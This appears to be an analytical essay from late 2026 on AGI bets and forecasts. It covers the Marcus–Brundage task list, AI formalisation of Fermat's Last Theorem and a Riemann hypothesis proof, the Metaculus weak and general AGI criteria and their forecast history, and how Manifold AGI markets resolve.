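AI has come closest to meeting the proof task. In early September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

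Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a proof of the same theorem, checked the result. He reports in *FLT* (2026), on Xena, his blog about Lean, that he compiled the code and it passed. Claude had followed an account of the original proof from 1995 and thousands of pages of supporting literature. Its proof covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and other mathematicians had already formalised the smaller cases.

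Buzzard thought the project told mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, which almost all of them already accepted. This is an advantage for the bet, because the task is to convert proofs "written in natural language", and Claude did that with one of the hardest proofs of the twentieth century. Marcus and Brundage have not yet set the limit on extra reading for each paper, but it is unlikely to be thousands of pages.

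A new theorem proved by AI is weaker evidence for this task, because an AI looking for its own proof can choose a route that suits the existing libraries and avoid steps that are awkward to formalise, while an AI converting a published proof has to deal with whatever the author wrote. For example, TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a formal language instead of as a conventional paper, so there was no full proof in prose for an AI to convert.

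The main remaining difficulty is that the task covers "arbitrary" proofs. Number theorists have studied and explained the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades, but an ordinary paper has had far fewer readers, and Buzzard notes that some papers rely on results "known to the experts". An AI might have to repair such a gap before it could formalise the proof. If 2% of published proofs had gaps that nobody could repair, the chance that 20 randomly chosen papers were all sound would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The judges would have to decide whether to replace a faulty paper or count it as a failure. Replacing it would be fairer, since no mathematician could formalise it either.

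Other results suggest that Fermat's Last Theorem was not a special case. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of a recent counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Axiom Prover leads Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 45% came with some Lean code, as Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

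In the same post he says that Lean code written by AI is an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests before relying on it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper, because a wrong definition could make a hard theorem easy. Buzzard used a checking tool called comparator on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The judges would need a specialist to do similar work for all 20 papers.

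An attempt at the test could start with papers whose theorems mathematicians have already translated into Lean. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* presents 50 theorems published in the 2020s in the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal. Buzzard's team translated the statements and left out the proofs. An AI that supplied 20 of those proofs by following the published papers would come very close to passing the test in the bet.

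Specialists also worry about the quality of formal proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Marcus and Brundage require only that a computer can verify the proof, so a long and clumsy one would pass. Cost might matter more than quality. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more on Fermat's Last Theorem than his own £1 million, which would exceed the suggested limit for a task, but 20 ordinary papers should need much less computing.

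The Fermat project might also count toward the coding task. Its proof is more than 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language, and a machine has checked all of them. Brundage could argue that Claude had therefore written more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Marcus could reply that he meant software that does something for a user, and the task's reference to a non-expert user supports that reading.

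### Does the Riemann hypothesis count as a Nobel-caliber discovery?

In November 2026, Claude and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed and had been open for 167 years. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of Lean code passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

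If the judges accept this result as the "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" discovery, Brundage may be able to win the bet without a book or a screenplay.

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the task requires work of that caliber, and few results in any field are as famous as this proof. A stricter judge could reject it because the task says "scientific" and mathematics is not a science, but that would be a harsh reading, since it would exclude a result for its subject rather than its importance. Marcus also wrote the task to test whether AI was smarter than any human, and the proof is clearly relevant to that question.

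Marcus has a better argument over whether the proof is "paradigm-shifting". Most mathematicians already believed that the hypothesis was true, so the proof did not overturn their view of prime numbers. It could still change the field if its methods solved other problems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), Alpöge wrote that the method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a much larger family of functions. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere, and its 76,000 lines of Lean will take time to read, though the judges may know more by 2028.

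The condition of "little or no human involvement" could matter most. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", which doesn't specify who did what. The judges could reasonably call his involvement little if he picked the problem, started the runs and checked the results, but not if he supplied the central idea. They are free to ask Anthropic, which should be able to answer from its records of the work.

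Brundage could also point to other mathematics. Planned Obsolescence counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by August, and OpenAI's 722 papers followed in October. Three of those papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* recounts that Daniel Litt, who had helped clarify the proof task, had by then conceded a bet over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. But a good journal publishes many papers a year that nobody would compare with Nobel-winning work, so these results help Brundage only if at least one of them is important enough.

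*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of less than $3, though its first score was in the high eighties. When the researchers looked into its mistakes, Astra's responses firmly rejected the experts' answers, and in several cases the experts found subtle errors in their own calculations.

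People had chosen all 50 problems, and each had a definite answer. A discovery usually begins with deciding what is worth asking. In most sciences it also needs an experiment, and Nobel committees normally wait for confirmation. An AI could propose a correct theory of dark matter in 2027 and still have no evidence for it when the judges met. A mathematical proof needs no experiment, so the Riemann hypothesis is Brundage's best candidate.

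### Books and screenplays

The two writing tasks remain the hardest for Brundage. In September 2026 Marcus cited Pulitzer-worthy novels and articles as things the smartest people can write and machines can't. People who expect fast progress also complained about AI's prose. When Planned Obsolescence reported the run of new theorems in August, several readers replied that AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the papers themselves. The blog's author, who thinks an intelligence explosion in 2026 is possible, mentioned in a footnote "how poor AI agents' writing still is".

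The same blog had set a harder test of fiction. From a one-paragraph prompt, an AI had to write either a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as the admired Counterfeit Monkey, or a visual novel clearly better than a well-known one. The blog's author had given this a 20% chance by the end of the year, and in August AI clearly could not do it. As with a novel, the writer of a game that long has to keep characters, jokes and clues consistent while holding a reader's interest for hours.

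Computing costs are no obstacle. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, a 130,000-token novel costs $6.50. The suggested $1 million would pay for about 150,000 drafts, or 1,500 if planning and revision made each one a hundred times as expensive. The budget becomes more useful as AI gets better at judging fiction, because somebody has to find the best draft. If AI can't reliably tell an outstanding novel from a competent one, people must do the reading, and ten person-weeks is enough for perhaps 50 or 60 novels.

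The task also requires "books, fiction and non-fiction", so one excellent novel would not be enough. Prize-winning non-fiction often takes years of interviewing people and reading archival papers that nobody has scanned. An AI could email witnesses and interview them by telephone, but a person would have to visit the archive. The judges would then have to decide whether fetching documents counts as human involvement, even if the AI wrote every word.

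A screenplay may be the easier of the two writing tasks because it is much shorter than a novel and needs no archive, although people usually judge a script by the film that a director and actors make from it. The evidence from AI-made films is indirect. In August, Planned Obsolescence looked for a four-minute film made from a short prompt, with at least two characters, a somewhat coherent plot and no glaring visual faults. The best examples that AI models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. This may reflect the limits of video generation more than those of scriptwriting. Planned Obsolescence also said that a ten-minute film of festival standard by the end of the year would not be very surprising, but an Oscar-caliber feature script is a much higher standard.

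For both tasks, the judges could mix AI manuscripts with unpublished work by leading authors and ask experienced readers to rank them without knowing who wrote what. This would prevent readers from marking a manuscript down because a machine wrote it. The judges would still have to decide whether ranking equally in a small trial is enough to call a manuscript Pulitzer or Oscar caliber.

### The ten tasks compared

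The last column separates gaps in what AI can do from gaps that a trial or a ruling by the judges could close.

| Task | Evidence for AI | What a pass still needs | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Indirect: Astra can find details in very long texts | A trial on new films, including humour and accurate summaries | Testing, perhaps ability |
| Novels | 100% on retrieval from texts longer than most novels | Reliable answers about what new novels imply | Testing |
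| Biographies and obituaries | Models write fluent short prose | Fact-checked work of New York Times quality | Ability and wording ("obvious") |
| Video games | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours | A few hours each with many kinds of new game | Testing and wording ("almost any") |
| Legal briefs | A program can check that every case exists | Persuasive briefs with no invented cases | Testing |
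| 10,000 lines of code | Indirect: simple story games from a one-paragraph prompt look feasible | A program from a plain description, without expert help | Testing and wording ("bug-free") |
| Books | A budget large enough for thousands of drafts | An outstanding novel and an outstanding work of non-fiction | Ability |
| Screenplays | Indirect: progress with short films | An outstanding full-length script | Ability |
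| Scientific discoveries | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A ruling on mathematics and on Alpöge's part in the work | Wording |
| Published proofs | Fermat's Last Theorem formalised in 11 days | 20 out of 20 papers from different areas | Testing |

Marcus's figure of approximately zero is defensible if a task counts only after AI has passed a full trial, but it is too low as an estimate of what AI could do. AI could probably do the proof and reading tasks by December 2026. It seems close to doing the legal brief and video game tasks, and it is unclear whether it could do the code and film tasks. Brundage has another year, but he needs AI to do nearly all of these tasks and at least one of those involving books, screenplays or discoveries.

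### The 2022 offer to Musk

Musk would have been in a stronger position than Brundage if he had accepted Marcus's 2022 offer, because he would have needed one system to do only three of five tasks by 2029. Four of the five are also in Brundage's later bet, and the fifth is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The kitchen task looks far off. When Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about humanoid robots in September 2026, Brooks replied that none in use came anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity. Musk would therefore have needed three of the other four tasks. Proofs and novels are the most likely, and either films or code would have been the third. He would also have had to show that a single system could do all three, but an internal Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, while OpenAI's Astra achieved the long-text scores.

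In July 2026 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised Marcus for making concrete predictions but said they were not very good. The Fermat result two months later gave some support to both points. Marcus had written in 2022 that AI would not be able to formalise proofs in 2029, and this was specific enough for people to see three years early that he was probably wrong. His prediction about cooking still looks sound.

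## The two Metaculus questions: fixed lists of tests

Marcus and Brundage left most of the difficult decisions to their judges, whereas Metaculus's two AGI questions, written in 2020, were meant to leave as few as possible. Each question lists named tests, most with a numerical pass mark, and forecasters predict when a single AI system will be able to pass them all. By December 2026, AI had met some of the criteria, one of the contests used as a test had stopped running, and both questions were still open.

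### What the weak AGI question requires

Anthony opened Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) on 18 January 2020. A single "unified" system has to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest whose organisers offered a silver medal for passing the test in typed conversation.
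- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the dataset WinoGrande. These problems turn on a pronoun that only common sense can settle. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 this took 600 points out of 800. As the text stood in 2023, the system's training data could include fewer than ten SAT exams.
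- Learn the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The player moves through an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding traps.

"Unified" means that the same system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while playing the game. Anthony wanted to exclude a set of separate programs, each built for one test.

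According to the question, a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this. That overestimates people, since about three quarters of SAT candidates score below the required mathematics mark.

### What the general AI question requires

Metaculus opened the general AI question on 23 August 2020. Its tests are harder, and only "at least some humans" need to be able to complete them. Manifold's copy of the question also has four tests and a "unified" clause:

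- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, or something equivalent. The system may use a suitable robot body and instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics.
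- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only the system's first answer counts, and its program has to pass every test case for the problem.

This list has changed since the question opened. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in 2021, so Metaculus must have added both after the question opened. Manifold's copy of the question requires a 90% average on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of March 2026, requires only the 90% average.

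The difference could decide the result because MMLU's official answer key contains errors, and in the worst subjects there are enough to limit the score of a model that knows the material. Manifold promises to follow Metaculus's criteria, but a trader who reads only Manifold's page will expect a harder test than the one Metaculus now uses.

### Who can close the questions

Metaculus can resolve the general AI question in three ways, whichever comes first. Somebody can publicly demonstrate one system that meets all the criteria. The developers of an existing system can make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. Or the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author chooses in good faith, can decide by majority vote.

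The weak AGI question allows a demonstration or a developer's statement as evidence. Its three-person panel is similar to the general AI question's committee, but rules only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. Somebody must therefore put a system forward first, whereas the general AI committee could act even if no developer had claimed anything.

The weak question could close without a public test if a developer such as OpenAI said in a product announcement that its model meets the weak question's four criteria, and nobody objected. The statement would have to address those criteria, however. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", but AGI Society noted that he gave no definition or test, so his remark resolves neither question.

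Both questions resolve to the date when the successful system and its capabilities first became public, which may be long before anyone agrees that it succeeded. If a hobbyist shows in 2028 that a model from September 2026 can explore all 24 rooms, the wording supports either September 2026, when the developer announced the model, or 2028, when somebody first described the decisive ability.

### Which tests AI had passed by late 2026

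In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, went through the criteria for weak AGI on X. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he cited a post by Stefan Schubert that credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

This is a fair picture of what AI can do, but some details don't fit the criteria. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas but 77.7% on WinoGrande, the harder set that the question names. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in March 2023, and Google's PaLM 2 passed the 90% mark two months later with 90.9%.

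GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, 100 points more than it needed. OpenAI gave it the questions as text, with pictures only where a question required one, so this was not quite the test Anthony described. Current models can read a photographed page, so a new trial would probably settle that point. The limit on training data is harder to satisfy, and a model could break it even with a perfect score. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen far more than ten SAT exams, and its developer would struggle to show otherwise.

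Researchers have found that GPT-4.5 can pass short typed Turing tests, but nobody can enter it for the Loebner Prize, which last ran in 2019. No one ever won the silver medal. The criterion requires a test "of the type" that would win it, so another test could take its place, but forecasters have to guess which one Metaculus would accept.

Of the tests in the general AI question, MMLU is the one AI systems have most clearly passed. Google reported an average of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and later models have scored higher. It is less certain that any system has passed APPS. Given the software that AI agents now write, they should be able to score 90% on its interview exercises, but developers have moved on to newer coding tests and no qualifying score appears to be public.

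No AI system is known to have built the model Ferrari. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on general-purpose models. It tested whether several language models could perceive a scene and act reliably in it while controlling a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid, a real four-legged robot and other bodies. Building the car would also require a robot to pick up small parts, align them and fasten them in the right order, perhaps for hours, without breaking any.

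| Question | Criterion | Met by late 2026? | Best-placed system | Has anyone run the official test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Loebner-type Turing test | Probably | GPT-4.5 | No; the contest ended in 2019 |
| Weak AGI | 90% on Winograd schemas | Yes | PaLM 2 | Yes, on WinoGrande |
| Weak AGI | SAT mathematics | Score yes, training limit unproven | GPT-4 | Not under the stated conditions |
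| Weak AGI | 24 rooms in 100 hours | Not shown | Go-Explore, a specialised program | Not with a general system |
| General AI | Two-hour Turing test with images and audio | Not shown | None | Apparently not |
| General AI | Model Ferrari | Not shown | None | Apparently not |
| General AI | 90% average on MMLU | Yes | Gemini Ultra and later models | Yes |
| General AI | 90% on APPS interview problems | Probably within reach | No published qualifier | Apparently not |
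| Both | One unified system | Not shown | None | No |

### Montezuma's Revenge, the last missing item

A commentator had noticed before Mollick that an old video game was holding up the weak AGI question. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, the commentator called the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, came out. The commentator attributed the delay to Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" clause. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet 500 mana on "no" for the same two reasons. The Metaculus question stayed open past the end of 2025.

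Montezuma's Revenge became famous among AI researchers because simple trial and error fails on it. A learning program needs points to learn from, but the player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a skull before earning any. The DeepMind program that mastered Breakout in 2015 scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

Specialised programs have since done much better. *TopoExplore* (2026) gives results for Go-Explore, a program that records promising places in the game and returns to them to explore further. It reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of 50 runs. The median successful run took 42 million frames, or about 194 hours of play at 60 frames a second, which is nearly twice the limit. Go-Explore found its fifth room in less than five hours, so it spent most of the time on the later ones. A few runs may have finished within 100 hours, but even those wouldn't satisfy the question,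 because Go-Explore can't take the SAT or hold a conversation.

A good player also has little reason to visit every room. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) shows that a player can finish the first level after entering only 15 of its 24 rooms. A model could therefore beat the level and still be nine rooms short of the criterion.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, probably has much of the ability needed for Montezuma's Revenge, judging by its scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. However, the games in that benchmark wait for the player to move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

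Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, raised this problem in notes on GPT-4. He was confident that a specially trained version could pass the other three weak tests, but thought the model was too slow to play the game in real time. However, the question limits play to the "equivalent" of 100 hours, so a tester could presumably pause the game while the model thinks and count only time in the game.

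Laboratories have had little reason to try. A success would prove less than it would have in 2020, because a model might remember online guides to the game, as with Pokémon. Companies have turned to games that better test the skills needed for the work they want to sell. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four of Google's AI agents defeated Minecraft's final dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths. The researchers chose a task that takes more than a day of planning, programming and teamwork, and said complex software engineering demands the same skills.

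That result wouldn't have counted toward the weak AGI question even if the game had been the right one, because the question requires a system to play from the screen with the standard controls. The agents controlled their players by writing 2,783 programs with a software library.

The "unified" clause makes it harder to count successes by separate systems. Mollick's list drew on three models, and Go-Explore would be a fourth system. A current model could probably repeat what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did on the language tests. It would be harder to judge a model that writes and trains a separate program to play Montezuma's Revenge. Its supporters could say that one system had done everything, since people also use tools. A skeptic could reply that the model had produced the kind of specialised component that Anthony wanted to rule out. The three-person panel would have to settle such a dispute.

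The weak AGI question can therefore stay open after AI has achieved most of what the question was meant to measure. No organisation is responsible for running the four tests on one model. A developer would get some publicity from running them, but it can get more from a mathematical proof or a new benchmark.

### How the forecasts moved

Forecasters expected weak AGI much sooner in 2023 than they had in 2020. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of an article from the German AI news site The Decoder, gives a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the first forecasts. The table gives the medians for both questions from then on, with the middle-50% range in brackets where an archived copy shows it.

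| Date of copy or report | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 (November 2027 – December 2041) | Metaculus |
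| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
| December 2025 | – | May 2033 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |

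From 2023 to mid-2026, the median forecast date for weak AGI moved later almost as fast as time passed. It was 30 months away in July 2023, about 21 months in July 2025 and 24 months in June 2026. This could happen without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. Each month without a qualifying demonstration rules out some of the early dates, and a forecaster who thinks the tests are easy but nobody will run them has to keep moving the date later.

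Mollick also observed in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This can be right only if most of the median's fall from 2042 happened in the second half of 2022, or if The Decoder's "about a year ago" refers to an earlier date than it seems to. The table has no figure from November 2022 to confirm his observation.

The median date for general AI moved from April 2030 to June 2033 during 2025. It became earlier by more than two years between June 2026 and the latest copy.

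The date of the latest copy is uncertain, because one record gives 26 July 2026 and another gives 26 October. GPT-6 Astra came out between the two, in early September, so the figures can't show whether its release moved the forecasts. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to weak AGI before 23 September 2026. That was a bold prediction about the next two months if the copy is from July, but the date had already passed if it is from October. An October forecast could still make sense, because Metaculus might later decide that an existing model had qualified, or it could come from users who had not updated their forecasts.

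### What accuracy is worth to a forecaster

The general AI question is scheduled to run until 24 December 2199, almost as long as the weak one. Metaculus averages scores over that whole period, so people who start forecasting now have even less to gain than those who started in 2020.

Suppose Lena joins the weak AGI question in December 2026 and it resolves at the latest median, in September 2027. Her forecast will have been active for nine months of the question's 180-year life, or about 0.4%. If the same forecast would have scored 100 points over the full period, she gets about 0.4. On the general AI question, she would get about 2.2 points if it resolved in November 2030.

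Metaculus also has a spot score, which measures a forecast at one fixed moment. For both questions that moment was two days after opening, on 20 January 2020 for the weak AGI question and 25 August 2020 for the general AI question. Lena missed both dates by more than six years, so she can't earn a spot score on either question.

Forecasters who expect AGI in the distant future have a different problem, which is the long wait for a score. In July 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 1.5% chance that weak AGI would arrive after 2200, and nobody who holds that view now will live to see it confirmed. Even a forecaster who expects it in the 2060s would have to wait decades.

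People still forecast out of interest, or because others quote the result. About 1,800 have entered a date for weak AGI, and some probably think carefully. But every update takes time and earns almost nothing, and the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight. So the median may depend heavily on people who enjoy following AI news, whether or not they are the most accurate.

### The label and the fine print

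Some forecasters have complained for years that readers see "AGI" in a question's title and ignore its criteria. Press coverage supports their complaint. The headline that Lifeboat Foundation reposted in 2023 described an AI that passes four tests as "human-like AI". The Decoder wrote that weak AGI should be able to do all the tasks a typical college graduate can easily do, but the question states only that such a graduate could easily complete the listed tests.

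Even people who discuss the detailed criteria can get them wrong. Blockchain.News said the missing Atari game was one "such as Breakout or Space Invaders", but a program had mastered both more than a decade earlier. It also reported GPT-4's SAT result as about 75% accuracy, but the criterion is a rank among students, not the share of correct answers.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts some of the blame on the platforms, complaining in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus catch people out by "gaming resolution criteria". That is harsh on the two AGI questions, whose criteria are public and mostly precise. But Metaculus encourages the confusion by running further questions with titles such as "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?" Readers who see that title next to the general AI forecast are unlikely to think of tests such as assembling a model car.

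Forecasters may also be going by the label rather than the four tests. If so, the median of September 2027 is their estimate of when something that feels like AGI will arrive. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" and vote on them, which gives some idea of what they have in mind. In October 2025 the top factor on the weak AGI question, with 27 votes, was a Chinese war with Taiwan. The second, with 22, was a joke about an AI studying at an art school in Vienna. The others concerned reliable AI agents, electricity grids and contracts for computing power, and none of the factors mentioned Montezuma's Revenge or any other test.

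A war over Taiwan would matter under either reading, because it could cut off the supply of chips and delay AI progress. Voters also stake nothing, and they may not be the people who make careful forecasts. Still, a newcomer who read only the key factors would not learn that the question depended on an Atari game.

However, forecasts on another Metaculus question put superintelligence before general AI. The question is how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the latest median was 28.1. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weak AGI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. In November 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence about two and a half years before general AI.

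This order is reasonable if forecasters are thinking of the detailed criteria, because a system could outthink every scientist before anybody had given it hands good enough for the Ferrari test or organised a two-hour Turing test. It would make no sense if they were thinking only of the labels, since a superintelligent AI would already be generally intelligent. The calculation is rough because medians from separate questions don't strictly add up. Also, only 357 people had forecast the gap, compared with 1,900 for general AI, and the smaller group may be more optimistic.

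The forecasts about the Atari game are similarly puzzling. In May 2025, the 61 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected that by January 2026 AI would be able to learn the game in under 30 minutes. Two months later, the median forecast for weak AGI was May 2027. If both groups were right, the game was not the main obstacle. The weak AGI forecasters might have allowed extra time for AI to visit all 24 rooms, for someone to build one system that could pass all four tests, or for a delay before anyone checked. Some might also have felt that 2026 was too early for AGI.

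There is stronger evidence that readers follow the label than that forecasters do. The Manifold trader who bet on "no" because of the game and the "unified" clause had clearly read the criteria. Most forecasters probably start from a general view of AI progress and adjust it for the tests they remember.

### Easier or harder than ordinary AGI?

The weak AGI question is easier to satisfy than most people's idea of AGI. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to manage a project, learn a job over several months or notice that its instructions made no sense. The remaining obstacles are an unusual game and the need for somebody to test one system on everything. A "yes" would therefore show less than the question's name suggests, and readers can infer little about how far AI has to go from the question still being open.

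People disagree about whether the general AI question's criteria are too demanding or too weak for AGI. Matuschak thought they described a weak superintelligence, although he already considered GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". A small Manifold market on whether the question is too weak leans toward yes. Its creator worried that a rigid system that couldn't develop truly new abilities for itself might pass every test.

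Both objections have some force. MMLU and APPS are less demanding than most people's idea of AGI, since a model can do well on exam questions and short exercises without being able to do a professional's job. The two-hour Turing test is broader, because the judges can ask about anything. The Ferrari assembly test goes beyond definitions of AGI that cover only mental work. An AI could do most office jobs better than people, and the question could still stay open for years because no robot could assemble the car. The committee might find this absurd and vote to close the question, but the criteria would give it little support.

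## Manifold markets and company announcements of AGI

Anyone can write a question about AGI on Manifold, even one with contradictory rules. *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* resolves "yes" if somebody announces AGI after 31 December 2027, but "no" if nobody has announced it by the end of 2027. If AGI were first announced in February 2028, the market should already have resolved "no". Four people had traded on it, and the price stood at 60%.

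The larger AGI markets make more sense, but each still depends on the wording and judgment of one person, who may change the question or leave the site.

### From question to payout

Suppose Dana claims that an AI will run a small firm's books by the end of 2029, and wants to know what other people think. She writes a question with criteria and a closing date, and puts some mana into a pool of "yes" and "no" shares. Traders buy from this pool, so they don't have to wait for someone to take the other side.

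In a simplified version of Manifold's formula, the number of "yes" shares in the pool times the number of "no" shares must be the same before and after each trade. The price is:

price of "yes" = "no" shares in pool / all shares in pool

If the pool holds 100 shares of each kind, the price is 50%. Omar then spends 50 mana on "no". Manifold turns his mana into 50 new shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, and he takes out 83 "no" shares, which brings the product of the two share counts back to 10,000. The pool now has 150 "yes" shares and about 67 "no" shares, so the price falls to 31%. If Dana had started with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same purchase would have moved the price only to 48%.

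When the market closes, Dana resolves it to "yes", "no" or a percentage. She can also choose "N/A", which cancels every trade and returns the stakes. If she has deleted her account, the site's moderators decide.

Until then Dana can clarify her question, and a clarification can change the meaning of bets people have already made. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 248 traders, and its creator promised to resolve ambiguities by "best judgement". One of its many predictions was that Elon Musk's company xAI would sell shares to the public. After xAI merged with SpaceX, a trader asked whether a sale of SpaceX shares would count, and the creator said yes. The answer was reasonable, but it meant that anyone who had bet "no" on xAI would now lose if SpaceX sold shares to the public.

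Another prediction was that OpenAI's GPT-4o would remain free. The creator told a trader that it was still free, then discovered that it had only seemed free because of a forgotten paid subscription, and resolved the prediction "no". A label on the creator's comment shows that the creator bought 217 mana of "no". The trader thought "N/A" would be fairer, because the model had stopped being free in August 2025, before the year in question began. The creator disagreed, and the result stood.

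### A general definition whose author left

Manifold's best-known AGI series has a market titled "Will we get AGI before…" for almost every year up to 2048. A user called RemNi wrote the series and defined AGI in every market as a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". The listed abilities include planning, abstract thought, learning quickly and learning from experience. A market resolves "yes" if someone creates such a system and announces it publicly before the year in the title begins.

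A trader asked how RemNi would know. RemNi had not found criteria that seemed right, planned to stay close to the general consensus, and promised to write a list if no suitable one turned up. RemNi then deleted the account without writing one.

In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator called dreev asked traders whether the series should copy *AGI When?*, the market about a high-quality Turing test. Several objected. One said many people would fail such a test if the judges seriously suspected them of being machines. Another pointed out that AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so the first AGI might fail for a year or two because it would not pretend to be human.

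The alternative was a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could replace a person working from home. One trader thought this was still weaker than RemNi's definition, because an AI might replace a programmer without being able to learn from experience. Another replied that an AI could hardly do most remote jobs without that ability. An account run by three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later wrote in the discussion of the 2027 market that the three were not AGI, partly because they lacked persistent learning.

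On 2 November 2025 the moderators tied the series to dreev's Manifold market *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* If that market resolves "no" for a given year and all earlier ones, the corresponding RemNi market also resolves "no". If it resolves "yes", the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty". People who had bought "yes" under RemNi's definition now also needed dreev's market to resolve "yes", and even that would not guarantee a payout.

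The market that now governs the series still lacked a clear definition in a 2025 copy, where dreev told people in capital letters not to trade until it had one. By then, 40 people had traded anyway. The general idea was that anyone hiring a remote worker should prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons to choose a person. An AI that was both slower and more expensive than a human wouldn't count. Dreev also wrote that a company's claim would not be enough and that "we'll err on the side of disbelieving".

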